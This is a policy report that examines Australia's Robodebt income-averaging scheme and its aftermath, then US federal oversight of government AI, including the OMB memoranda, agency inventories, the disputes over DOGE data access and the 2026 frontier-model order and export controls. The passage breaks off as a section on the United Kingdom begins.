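Robodebt was an automated calculation that spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights. It did not use machine learning. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used it to demand repayment from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, and many of the debts were wrong. The scheme matters for AI oversight because automated decisions caused harm on a large scale, one agency used data that another had collected, and the people affected had to prove the result wrong. Government use of AI can create the same problems, and AI systems can be much harder to examine than Robodebt, whose central step was a single division.

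A royal commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) led by the former judge Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The report's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging created debts

Australian income support depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so someone who earns nothing in a fortnight gets help even if they earned well earlier in the year. Recipients declared their fortnightly earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits. Employers reported wages to the tax office, but they only had to give the financial year in which a person worked, not exact dates.

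Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight (in Australian dollars) for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no earnings in her 13 fortnights on benefits. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the program divides it by 26:

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

It now looks as if she failed to declare $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $13,000 in all, although she hid nothing.

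The size of her debt depends on the benefit rules. To use invented figures, if the benefit is $600 a fortnight and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $100, someone who earned $1,000 in a fortnight would lose $450. Over 13 fortnights the program would calculate an overpayment of $5,850, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty would raise the debt to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

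Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have done no harm in this example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job. It fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, DHS told recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the program averaged their income and raised a debt. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week.

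Many people had little chance of answering the letters from DHS. It asked about wages from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times. The Australian calculation produced the debt itself, whereas the model in the Dutch childcare scandal helped choose whose claims officials would check.

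### The legal advice of 2014

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits law and policy, while DHS made the payments and recovered debts. DHS officials outlined the scheme in June 2014 and told DSS about it in October, according to the legal magazine LSJ. In November, DSS lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The commission found no evidence that DSS gave DHS this advice at the time.

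In February 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services told ministers in writing that the Department of Social Services considered new legislation necessary. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed on 20 February that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. Its drafters left out income averaging and wrote, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

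Officials were under pressure to find savings, and they expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Staff at the Department of Social Services also usually shared legal advice only when another department asked for it, because they feared that sharing it would end its legal confidentiality. According to a summary of the commission's report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released, the commission doubted this reasoning because the confidentiality belonged to the government as a whole.

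The government's standing instructions on legal work already required agencies to share legal advice that was likely to be significant to another agency, but DSS did not do so in 2014. The instructions also required agencies to report significant legal issues to a central office in the Attorney-General's Department. That office asked DHS in January 2017 whether Robodebt raised such an issue, but neither DHS nor DSS reported one. A duty to share information would have been useful in the Dutch case, but it achieved little in Australia because the officials who decided whether it applied had a reason to stay silent.

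The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission.

### What the Ombudsman heard in 2017

By the end of 2016 the press had reported many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Australian counterpart of the Dutch National Ombudsman, opened an investigation early in 2017. DSS officials knew that the investigation covered the scheme's legality, but did not mention the 2014 advice when they met the ombudsman's staff on 16 January.

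DSS then asked for another opinion from one of the lawyers who had written that advice. This time the lawyer wrote that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort" when a recipient had not supplied better information, but cited no legislation or court ruling. The commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced the lawyer.

In February the ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. DSS sent the new opinion and held back the old one. But DHS had separately given the ombudsman the 2015 minute to ministers, which mentioned the need for legislation. When the ombudsman's staff asked about this, DSS sent both opinions on 1 March. It said DHS had since changed the process to meet DSS's concerns, which was untrue.

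The ombudsman therefore had the two conflicting opinions before finishing the report. Staff had drafted a passage on legality, but the acting ombudsman left it out. The report, published in April 2017, criticised the scheme's planning and communication but concluded that the rules built into the program accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials later cited it to answer critics. The commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

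In March 2019 the ombudsman removed a section on legality from a follow-up report after the head of the Department of Human Services insisted that the scheme's legal position was not uncertain. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised the department that a woman suing over a debt calculated by averaging her income had good prospects of winning.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people the royal commission had referred to it, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key statements from its investigation would have been inadmissible in court.

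Early 2017 was the best chance to limit the damage. In the commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt then. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 220,439 DHS reviews before that point and 928,751, about four-fifths of the total, under later versions of the scheme. A critical report from the ombudsman might not have ended Robodebt, since the ombudsman can only make recommendations, but it would have deprived ministers of their main defence.

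### Tax records and tribunal rulings

The tax office supplied the income records without clearly understanding how DHS used them. Its staff began asking questions in late 2016, after the press reports, but the data exchange continued. Under a 2004 protocol, DHS was supposed to destroy old data and have staff examine mismatches by hand, but it had kept the data and dropped the manual checks. DHS published a new protocol in 2017 without consulting or informing the tax office.

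Tax officials commit an offence if they disclose a person's tax affairs, unless a legal exception applies. The government argued that the tax office did not have to be certain exactly how DHS would use the records. The commission doubted this and thought there was a serious question about whether the disclosures were lawful.

DHS had also stopped using the stricter of two systems for supervising data matching, a 1990 act that allows no more than nine rounds of matching a year and requires agencies to report to Parliament. In its 2016–17 annual report, DHS announced that it no longer worked under the act and had begun following voluntary guidelines from the privacy regulator, the OAIC. The Australian National Audit Office later found no documented reason or legal advice for the change. The OAIC's *Securing personal information* examined the tax office's side of the exchange, but keeping data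 secure does not prevent an agency from calculating false debts from them.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members cancelled some averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. One ruling, on 8 March 2017, had implications for the whole scheme because it held that an average was not enough evidence of what someone had earned. DHS did not appeal. It complied with each ruling in the individual case but kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had succeeded. DHS had agreed to refer significant rulings to DSS but did not refer these early ones.

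In mid-2018 DHS referred a ruling, and DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for its opinion. In a draft that arrived that August, the firm rejected averaging. DSS paid for the advice but never had it finalised and did not act on it.

Two court cases in 2019 made the government change its position. In the first, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averages alone could not prove a debt. DHS, by then called Services Australia, took five weeks to tell its minister about this advice and more than six to tell DSS. On 19 November the minister announced an end to debts based only on averaging. Soon afterwards, the Federal Court ended the second case by declaring that averaged income could not establish a debt.

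### What it cost

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under $2,000 each, and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020 and agreed to further compensation in 2025. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. Fewer people received refunds, probably because many victims had never paid the debts.

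Robodebt also failed to save money. The government had budgeted for $4.77 billion in savings by mid-2022, but the scheme brought in only an estimated $406 million. It cost $971 million to set up, run and wind back, for a net loss of $565 million. The harm to recipients went well beyond money. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after DHS pursued them for debts, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

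### Which reforms the government has carried out

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The government counted 56, treating a proposal to open up Cabinet documents as a closing remark. It rejected that proposal and accepted the other 56, some only in principle.

Two recommendations addressed automated decisions directly. The first was to consider a consistent law on automation in government services, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The second was to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government committed to developing the legal framework, and the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* announced money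 for the work. The government promised only to consider the audit body, as the commission had recommended.

A government bill discussed in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* would require officials to help with the ombudsman's investigations. It would also give the ombudsman stronger powers, including direct access to agencies' records.

| Recommendation | Government's answer in 2023 | What followed |
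|---|---|---|
| State in budget proposals whether they need new legislation, and attach the legal advice | Accepted, but with summaries in place of full advice | Carried out by March 2026, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission |
| Oblige officials to assist the ombudsman | Accepted | Carried out by March 2026, according to the same investigation |
| Publish important tribunal rulings on benefits | Accepted, with a promise to require it by law | A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 |
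| Check that data exchanges with the tax office are lawful | Accepted | Government reported it complete by November 2024; auditors later found a gap |
| Review the management of data matching | Accepted | Still under way in November 2024; auditors later found the same gap |
| Consider a consistent law on automated decisions | Accepted, with a commitment to develop one | Money to develop the framework |
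| Consider a body to audit automated decisions | Accepted, with a promise to consider it | The 2023 response named no body and set no date |

The best independent evidence concerns data matching, and it is discouraging. The Australian National Audit Office used evidence up to November 2025 to examine how Services Australia protected personal information. It found that neither the new legal advice nor the review of data matching had considered the 1990 act, the law that DHS had stopped using. Services Australia had since asked its lawyers to consider the act, but they had not finished. The agency had published 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols, and none of the 13 stated whether the program was still running.

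The auditors also looked at privacy impact assessments, in which an agency examines a project's risks to personal information. Services Australia had completed 57 in three years, but the auditors found none that involved public consultation, and the agency does not publish them. Since 2020 it had received 18 freedom of information requests for them and refused 14, citing legal confidentiality. Much the same argument had been used to keep the 2014 advice inside DSS.

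### The present rules for AI in government

The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates the federal government's use of technology, introduced its first AI policy in September 2024. Each agency had to name an official accountable for carrying out the policy and, within six months, publish a statement on how it used AI, as reported in iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. Agencies also had to tell the Digital Transformation Agency about new high-risk uses. The policy exempted defence and national intelligence agencies, according to Brookes's *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*.

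The second version, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), took effect on 15 December 2025 and is more demanding. It gave agencies six months to decide their strategic position on AI, and they must still update their transparency statements every year. They must also name an owner for each AI use within the policy's scope and keep an internal register of those uses and owners. The APS Academy, which trains public servants, explains that agencies must send this register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

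The policy also requires agencies to assess the impact of AI uses within its scope. These include any use whose failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm, according to the computing society ACS (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency tested a draft of the assessment with other agencies before making it compulsory.

The public sees much less than the coordinator, because the transparency statements describe an agency's general approach and the register of individual uses is internal. A public tracker hosted by ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, keeps copies of the statements and shows how they change. For example, the Digital Transformation Agency revised its statement to add that it was using the AI assistant Copilot. Readers can learn from this that an agency has an AI assistant, but they would need more detail to find a mistake like Robodebt's income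 averaging.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) will know more about federal AI than any single department did about Robodebt. Agencies must name owners, keep registers and publish statements, but they do not have to wait for the DTA's approval. The DTA is a coordinating body, and a department can send it a complete register and still run a harmful system.

### Would these rules have stopped Robodebt?

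The best argument for requiring impact assessments and named owners is that the Department of Human Services already had most of the necessary information before the full launch. It knew that most people in the pilots had not made contact and that the Department of Social Services considered new legislation necessary. An impact assessment would have given officials a reason to bring these facts together and record what they would do about them. An official named as responsible for the system would have found it harder to leave the legal question to another department. The University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* predicts that the promised law and audit body will go some way towards making government accountable for automated decisions and AI.

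However, the AI policy might not have covered Robodebt. The scheme used a fixed formula that divided a number by 26, which is not AI in the usual sense, so DHS could reasonably have left it off an AI register. Canada avoids this problem by requiring impact assessments for automated decisions generally. Australia's promised law on automation could do the same, which makes it more relevant to another Robodebt than the AI policy is.

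Even if the policy had applied, DHS would have assessed its own scheme. In 2015 officials had to state on a Cabinet checklist whether the proposal needed legislation, and they answered incorrectly. Officials who were willing to leave averaging out of a Cabinet submission could have left it out of an impact assessment too. The new budget rules are somewhat stronger on this point. Officials must now state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, has reviewed and agreed with any advice on the need for legislation, although its lawyers can only assess the scheme as officials describe it to them.

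Greater access to documents would have been of limited help to the ombudsman. The ombudsman's investigators had the 2014 advice by March 2017, and the acting ombudsman still published a report that helped the scheme survive. With direct access to DSS's records, investigators could have found the advice without relying on the officials who wanted to hide it. But an ombudsman must also be willing to publish an unwelcome conclusion, and legislation cannot guarantee that willingness.

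Publishing tribunal rulings would probably have made more difference. Other recipients and their lawyers could have used the March 2017 ruling at once, and someone might have taken the issue to the Federal Court before 2019. Publication does not depend on DHS being honest about its own scheme, but someone still has to appeal first.

Holmes doubted that any set of rules would be enough, because the public service's ability to prevent another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day". Ministers wanted the savings and defended the scheme for years, and a policy offers limited protection against that because the government can rewrite it. Ministers would find it harder to ignore an independent audit body that was set up by law and could examine simple formulas as well as AI. But the commission proposed only that such a body monitor and audit automated decisions. Unless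 Parliament had also given it the power to suspend a system, a body like this could have exposed the averaging error in 2017 and still had to wait for ministers or a court to act.

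## The United States: chief AI officers, agency boards and central instructions

The American federal government has no general AI regulator, and no independent authority enforces data protection law against its agencies. It manages its own use of AI through a chain of command that runs from the president to the budget office and then to a senior official in each agency. This has an advantage over a forum of independent regulators because someone can give orders. But a new president can replace those orders, and most of the officials who check an agency's use of AI are employed by that agency.

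### From the president to the agency

The president sets policy through executive orders, which bind the executive branch without a vote in Congress. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, then instructs agencies through memoranda. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls these "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. OMB also reviews agencies' budget requests, so they have more reason to obey it than they would a coordinator with no influence over their budgets.

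Each agency head must name a chief AI officer, who promotes AI in the agency, tracks how staff use it and oversees compliance with the rules on risk. The 24 largest agencies must also have a governance board. The agency's deputy head chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the members include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, computer security, legal advice and the budget. In the triage example, a board like this would bring together officials who hold several of the missing pieces of information. The large agencies' chief AI officers also meet in a Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB chairs. Japan has a similar council.

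Agencies must list their AI uses once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the rules on managing risk, and none of these rules apply to AI that is part of a national security system.

Congress wrote the inventory into law in 2022, and an earlier act requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. Executive orders and OMB memoranda created the position of chief AI officer, so a president can redefine or abolish it without asking Congress. OMB has stated that its memoranda create no rights for the public. Someone harmed by a federal AI system may be able to sue under another law, but not just because the agency skipped a test that OMB required.

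### The record up to 2022

Early coordination was weak. In 2021 Federal News Network reported that an interagency working group had found dozens of separate groups on AI ethics, policy and technology across the government. Six bodies, including the AI caucuses in Congress, were working on government-wide policies. The Navy and the health department already had chief AI officers, but most agencies developing AI policies or tools were doing so for their own use.

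In autumn 2022, Stanford researchers checked whether the government had carried out two AI executive orders from Donald Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020 (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*). They divided the three measures into 45 requirements and searched public documents for evidence that officials had met each one. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

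The researchers could confirm that the government had met 11 of the requirements, about a quarter. It had missed seven, and they could not determine whether it had met another 26. These counts add up to 44, though the paper's summary says only that "fewer than 40 percent" were confirmed. Agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it, but that would be a limited defence because these laws were partly meant to let the public see what agencies were doing.

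One of the executive orders told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. About 18 months after the deadline, five of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues thought the order probably covered had published one. The Energy Department had written "None" in every section of its plan. The health department's plan was much more useful, listing 11 laws that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly and four regulatory actions it planned. The Transportation Department, which is responsible for the safety of cars and aircraft, had not published a plan.

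The inventories were also incomplete. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that might have had to publish one, 168 had no inventory of their own and no entries in their parent agency's. Many of these are small and may have had no AI to report. But 21 of the 37 largest parent agencies had also published nothing, and the failure rate was 47 per cent even by the most lenient count. The housing department stated in its inventory that it had no AI uses, although earlier research had found some there.

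Part of the problem was that nobody had clearly stated which agencies the rules covered. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee and got no answer. Agencies also lacked specialists to carry out the rules, since fewer than 2 per cent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020.

OMB also missed deadlines. The 2020 act gave it until October 2021 to tell agencies how to buy and use AI and reduce bias, but it did not issue that guidance until March 2024.

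### What OMB demanded, and what it changed

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, fixed several of the weaknesses the Stanford researchers had found. It made a named official in each agency responsible, set deadlines and listed uses that agencies should presume to affect people's safety or rights. For these uses, agencies had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. They then had to monitor the system and repeat the review at least once a year. If the system affected people's rights, they also had to check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups and consult the communities concerned.

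Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet these conditions or stop using the system. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year. A chief AI officer could also waive a condition after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer could not delegate this decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

Trump revoked the underlying executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum on 3 April. In the White House's announcement (2025), the official Lynne Parker promised to "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", and the federal chief information officer blamed bureaucracy and old purchasing rules for slow adoption. The replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), kept much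 of the earlier structure, as the title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* suggests. OMB merged the two sensitive categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept the waivers.

In December 2025, OMB issued narrower rules for buying large language models, the technology behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies must write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts.

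| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | M-26-04 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI that affects safety or rights | High-impact AI | Large language models the government buys |
| Main demands | Impact assessment, realistic testing, outside review, monitoring, checks for unequal results | Impact assessment, testing, internal review, monitoring, human oversight, a chance to appeal | Contract terms on truth-seeking and neutrality |
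| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 | 11 March 2026 for new purchasing policies |
| Exceptions | Waivers by the chief AI officer; extensions by OMB | Waivers by the chief AI officer; limited pilots the officer has certified | Include free open-source models and contractors' incidental use |
| If a system fails | The agency stops using it until it complies | The agency safely discontinues it | The agency can end the contract |

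After the change of president, the written rules still required agencies to switch off a failing system, but the new deadline gave them 16 more months. OMB also withdrew the old rules before any full one-year extension could run out, so an agency that obtained one in 2024 never had to meet the original conditions in full.

#### Smaller changes that matter

The chief AI officer's job has shifted towards promoting AI. A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who should not be "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The earlier rules also had them both promote AI and oversee its use. Combining the two tasks makes some sense, because someone who wants AI to succeed has a reason to avoid a scandal, but the same person can also waive the safety conditions.

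OMB also made it easier to decide that none of the conditions apply to a system. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could remove a use from the list of presumed sensitive uses, and doing so required a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The officer can reverse it, and agencies must publish a summary of each decision. For a manager who wants to move quickly, this route is still more attractive than a waiver because it removes every condition at once.

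OMB now encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a project's results accept its risks. That official must sign the impact assessment and receive comments from an internal reviewer who did not help develop the system. The reviewer can object but cannot stop the project. An official under pressure to deliver savings, as the managers of Australia's Robodebt scheme were, could read the objections and sign anyway, though it would at least be easier to trace responsibility afterwards.

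The rules on unequal treatment are also weaker. Suppose a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs used the triage tool. Under M-24-10, its staff would have had to compare the tool's results across demographic groups. If they had included language in the comparison, they would have found how much more often the tool missed urgent patients who spoke English poorly. M-25-21 still requires the department to examine possible effects on civil rights, and patients should be able to ask for a human review. But the memo does not explicitly require the comparison, and without it patients would have little reason to ask for a review.

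OMB's M-25-21 has the same gap as the Australian policy. It excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so it would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

Some analysts see agencies' greater freedom as the main difference between the two memoranda. The Federation of American Scientists describes M-25-21 as "more flexible" and "agency-driven". It has also found that agencies and suppliers can have difficulty following AI guidance as it accumulates on top of ordinary purchasing rules. Officials who spoke off the record to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wanted the government to add AI rules to its existing risk procedures, because separate structures might leave gaps. That is a reasonable argument for using an existing board, which OMB allows, but a less convincing one for dropping a particular test.

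M-26-04, by contrast, adds obligations for suppliers. Agencies can terminate a contract if the supplier does not comply, according to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* by Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* advises contractors to read the new clauses carefully. But Hickok (2026) objects that suppliers can evaluate their own models and that existing contracts receive little scrutiny. A supplier that evaluates its own models for neutrality is unlikely to lose a contract over the results. The rules expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

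### What the inventories show

Agencies now report far more than they did in 2022. *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports that they had listed 3,611 AI uses in 41 submissions by April 2026. The agencies classed 445 of these, about 12 per cent, as high-impact. This is an improvement in openness, and a journalist or member of Congress can use the lists to ask about a particular system.

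The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI uses had given incomplete or inaccurate information in their annual lists of those uses. In July 2025 it found that the number of uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, had grown from 32 to 282 over the same period, and with growth this fast an annual list is out of date for much of the year.

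It is much harder to tell whether the agencies followed the risk rules. Felt and Pan call implementation "uneven" and note that no law enforces consistent standards across the government. They also report that agencies struggle to hire AI specialists and that the government has shrunk or closed some of its technology units. They give no figures for waivers or for how many of the 445 high-impact systems met the deadline of 3 April 2026. Those figures, and a count of the systems that agencies changed or switched off, would be more useful than the total number of uses. The 445 also includes only systems that agencies themselves classified as high-impact, so an agency that classifies leniently will have fewer of them.

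### Who protects the government's records about people

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main law on federal records about individuals. It bars an agency from sharing a citizen's or permanent resident's record without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. The exceptions are broad. An agency's own employees may see a record if they need it for their work, and the agency may share it for a "routine use" that it has announced publicly and that is compatible with the reason for collecting the record.

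Congress added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act in 1988. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because two databases disagree, it must generally verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it. Australia's Robodebt scheme did almost the reverse, raising a debt when the recipient failed to explain the mismatch. The American matching rules apply whether an agency uses AI or a simple formula, so this older data protection law covers simple systems that OMB's AI rules leave out.

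The United States has no regulator like the Dutch data protection authority to enforce the Privacy Act. OMB advises agencies on the Act, and each agency has a senior privacy official who works for the agency's head. Individuals can sue, but only if they find out about a violation and can show that it harmed them.

Inspectors general, the auditors and investigators inside each large agency, provide a more independent check. They can see the agency's records and report to Congress, but cannot order it to stop a programme. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate them. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with one of its five members,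 too few to take formal decisions. A judge found two of those dismissals unlawful in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

#### The disputes over DOGE

On 20 January 2025 Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit rather than an ordinary department. He told agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. Within weeks DOGE staff were working in the systems that hold Americans' tax, payroll, student loan and social security data. In March he told agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. As with SyRI in the Netherlands, this coordination let officials combine more data about citizens without making the officials' own work more transparent.

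Trade unions, states and others sued. The government argued that DOGE staff counted as employees of the agencies where they worked and needed the records to find waste and modernise old software.

| Records | What trial judges did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury payment systems (case in New York) | Barred DOGE staff in February 2025 | The same judge later admitted named staff after training and vetting |
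| Education, personnel and Treasury records (case in Maryland) | Barred access in March 2025 | An appeals court suspended the order in April and overturned it in August |
| Social security records | Restricted access in March and April 2025 | The Supreme Court suspended the restriction on 6 June |
| Federal personnel records (case in New York) | Ruled in June 2025 that the agency had probably broken the Privacy Act, and limited access | |

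These interim orders applied only while the cases continued, so they did not settle how far the Privacy Act allows such access. The trial judges mostly doubted that DOGE staff needed so much personal data. The appeals court in the Maryland case gave more weight to the government's explanation and was less sure that the plaintiffs had suffered a harm they could sue over. The Supreme Court gave little reasoning for its Social Security order, which let DOGE staff have the records "to do their work".

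The courts acted within weeks, much faster than the Dutch court that stopped SyRI, but the judges depended on what the government told them. In August 2025 the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, complained that DOGE staff had put a copy of the country's social security database in a cloud system without adequate controls. Like Sandra Palmen in the Dutch tax administration, he could see a problem but lacked the power to stop it. The agency answered that it knew of no breach. In January 2026 government lawyers corrected earlier statements in the social security case. They acknowledged that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that one of them had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to examine voter rolls.

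### Who decides about the most advanced models

OMB's memoranda cover the government's own use of AI. In 2026 the government also had to decide how to handle companies' most capable models, some of which can find exploitable weaknesses in computer systems. On 2 June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that assigned this work to several agencies.

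The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. The framework would let a company give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through its standards institute. The order stated that this part did not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

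Officials had apparently argued over how strict the order should be. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed a "nearly identical" draft in late May, but The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that the final version was not a routine agreement among agencies.

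The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order did not define a covered model and relied on existing budgets. The Treasury was to lead a new clearinghouse for software weaknesses, though it had not specifically requested money for it. The standards institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their new models, but the order put other agencies in charge.

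Ten days after the order, and seven weeks before the framework was due, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. In a letter of 12 June, the department instructed the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) describes how Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The export restriction thus also removed both models from the American market.

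A senior official said Anthropic had responded badly to concerns about weaknesses in Fable 5 and had damaged the government's trust (Edward Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and National Security Council discussed the "unprecedented" controls. Companies have few ways to challenge such controls, since export control law exempts most actions taken under it from ordinary court review.

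OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that criticism was growing by the end of June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic, which had agreed to additional safeguards, restored the models the next day.

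*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But the Commerce Department may also have got what it wanted, since the company added safeguards within three weeks. Outsiders cannot easily judge which explanation is right without knowing what the government feared, what safeguards were added and what standard the models had to meet. A government that finds a dangerous weakness in a widely available model still needs a way to act quickly, and a voluntary framework does not provide one if the company refuses.

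The agencies that the president had put in charge of the framework could invite a company to cooperate. In June, the Commerce Department's power to stop a company mattered more than the executive order's division of tasks. Companies considering whether to stay out of the voluntary framework now know that the government has this power. The department may not have acted alone, since a senior administration official explained the June decision to the press.

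Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which seems fair even though the order disclaims licensing. An ordinary licensing system would at least have published conditions and a known procedure. In October, more than two months after the framework was due, the administration had not published it, and Conner listed basic uncertainties about which models it covered and who had access to it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

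## The United Kingdom: a voluntary forum of regulators and an ethics body without legal powers

The United Kingdom leaves its existing regulators to supervise AI, each in its own field and under laws that mostly predate the technology. Most are independent of ministers, so no office can instruct them as the American budget office instructs federal agencies. Four of the regulators coordinate through a voluntary forum. In 2018 the government set up a national centre to advise on ethics, but it never gave the centre legal powers and split it up in January 2025. A police ethics committee in the West Midlands provides better evidence on whether such advice changes decisions.

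### Four regulators in the forum and nine outside it

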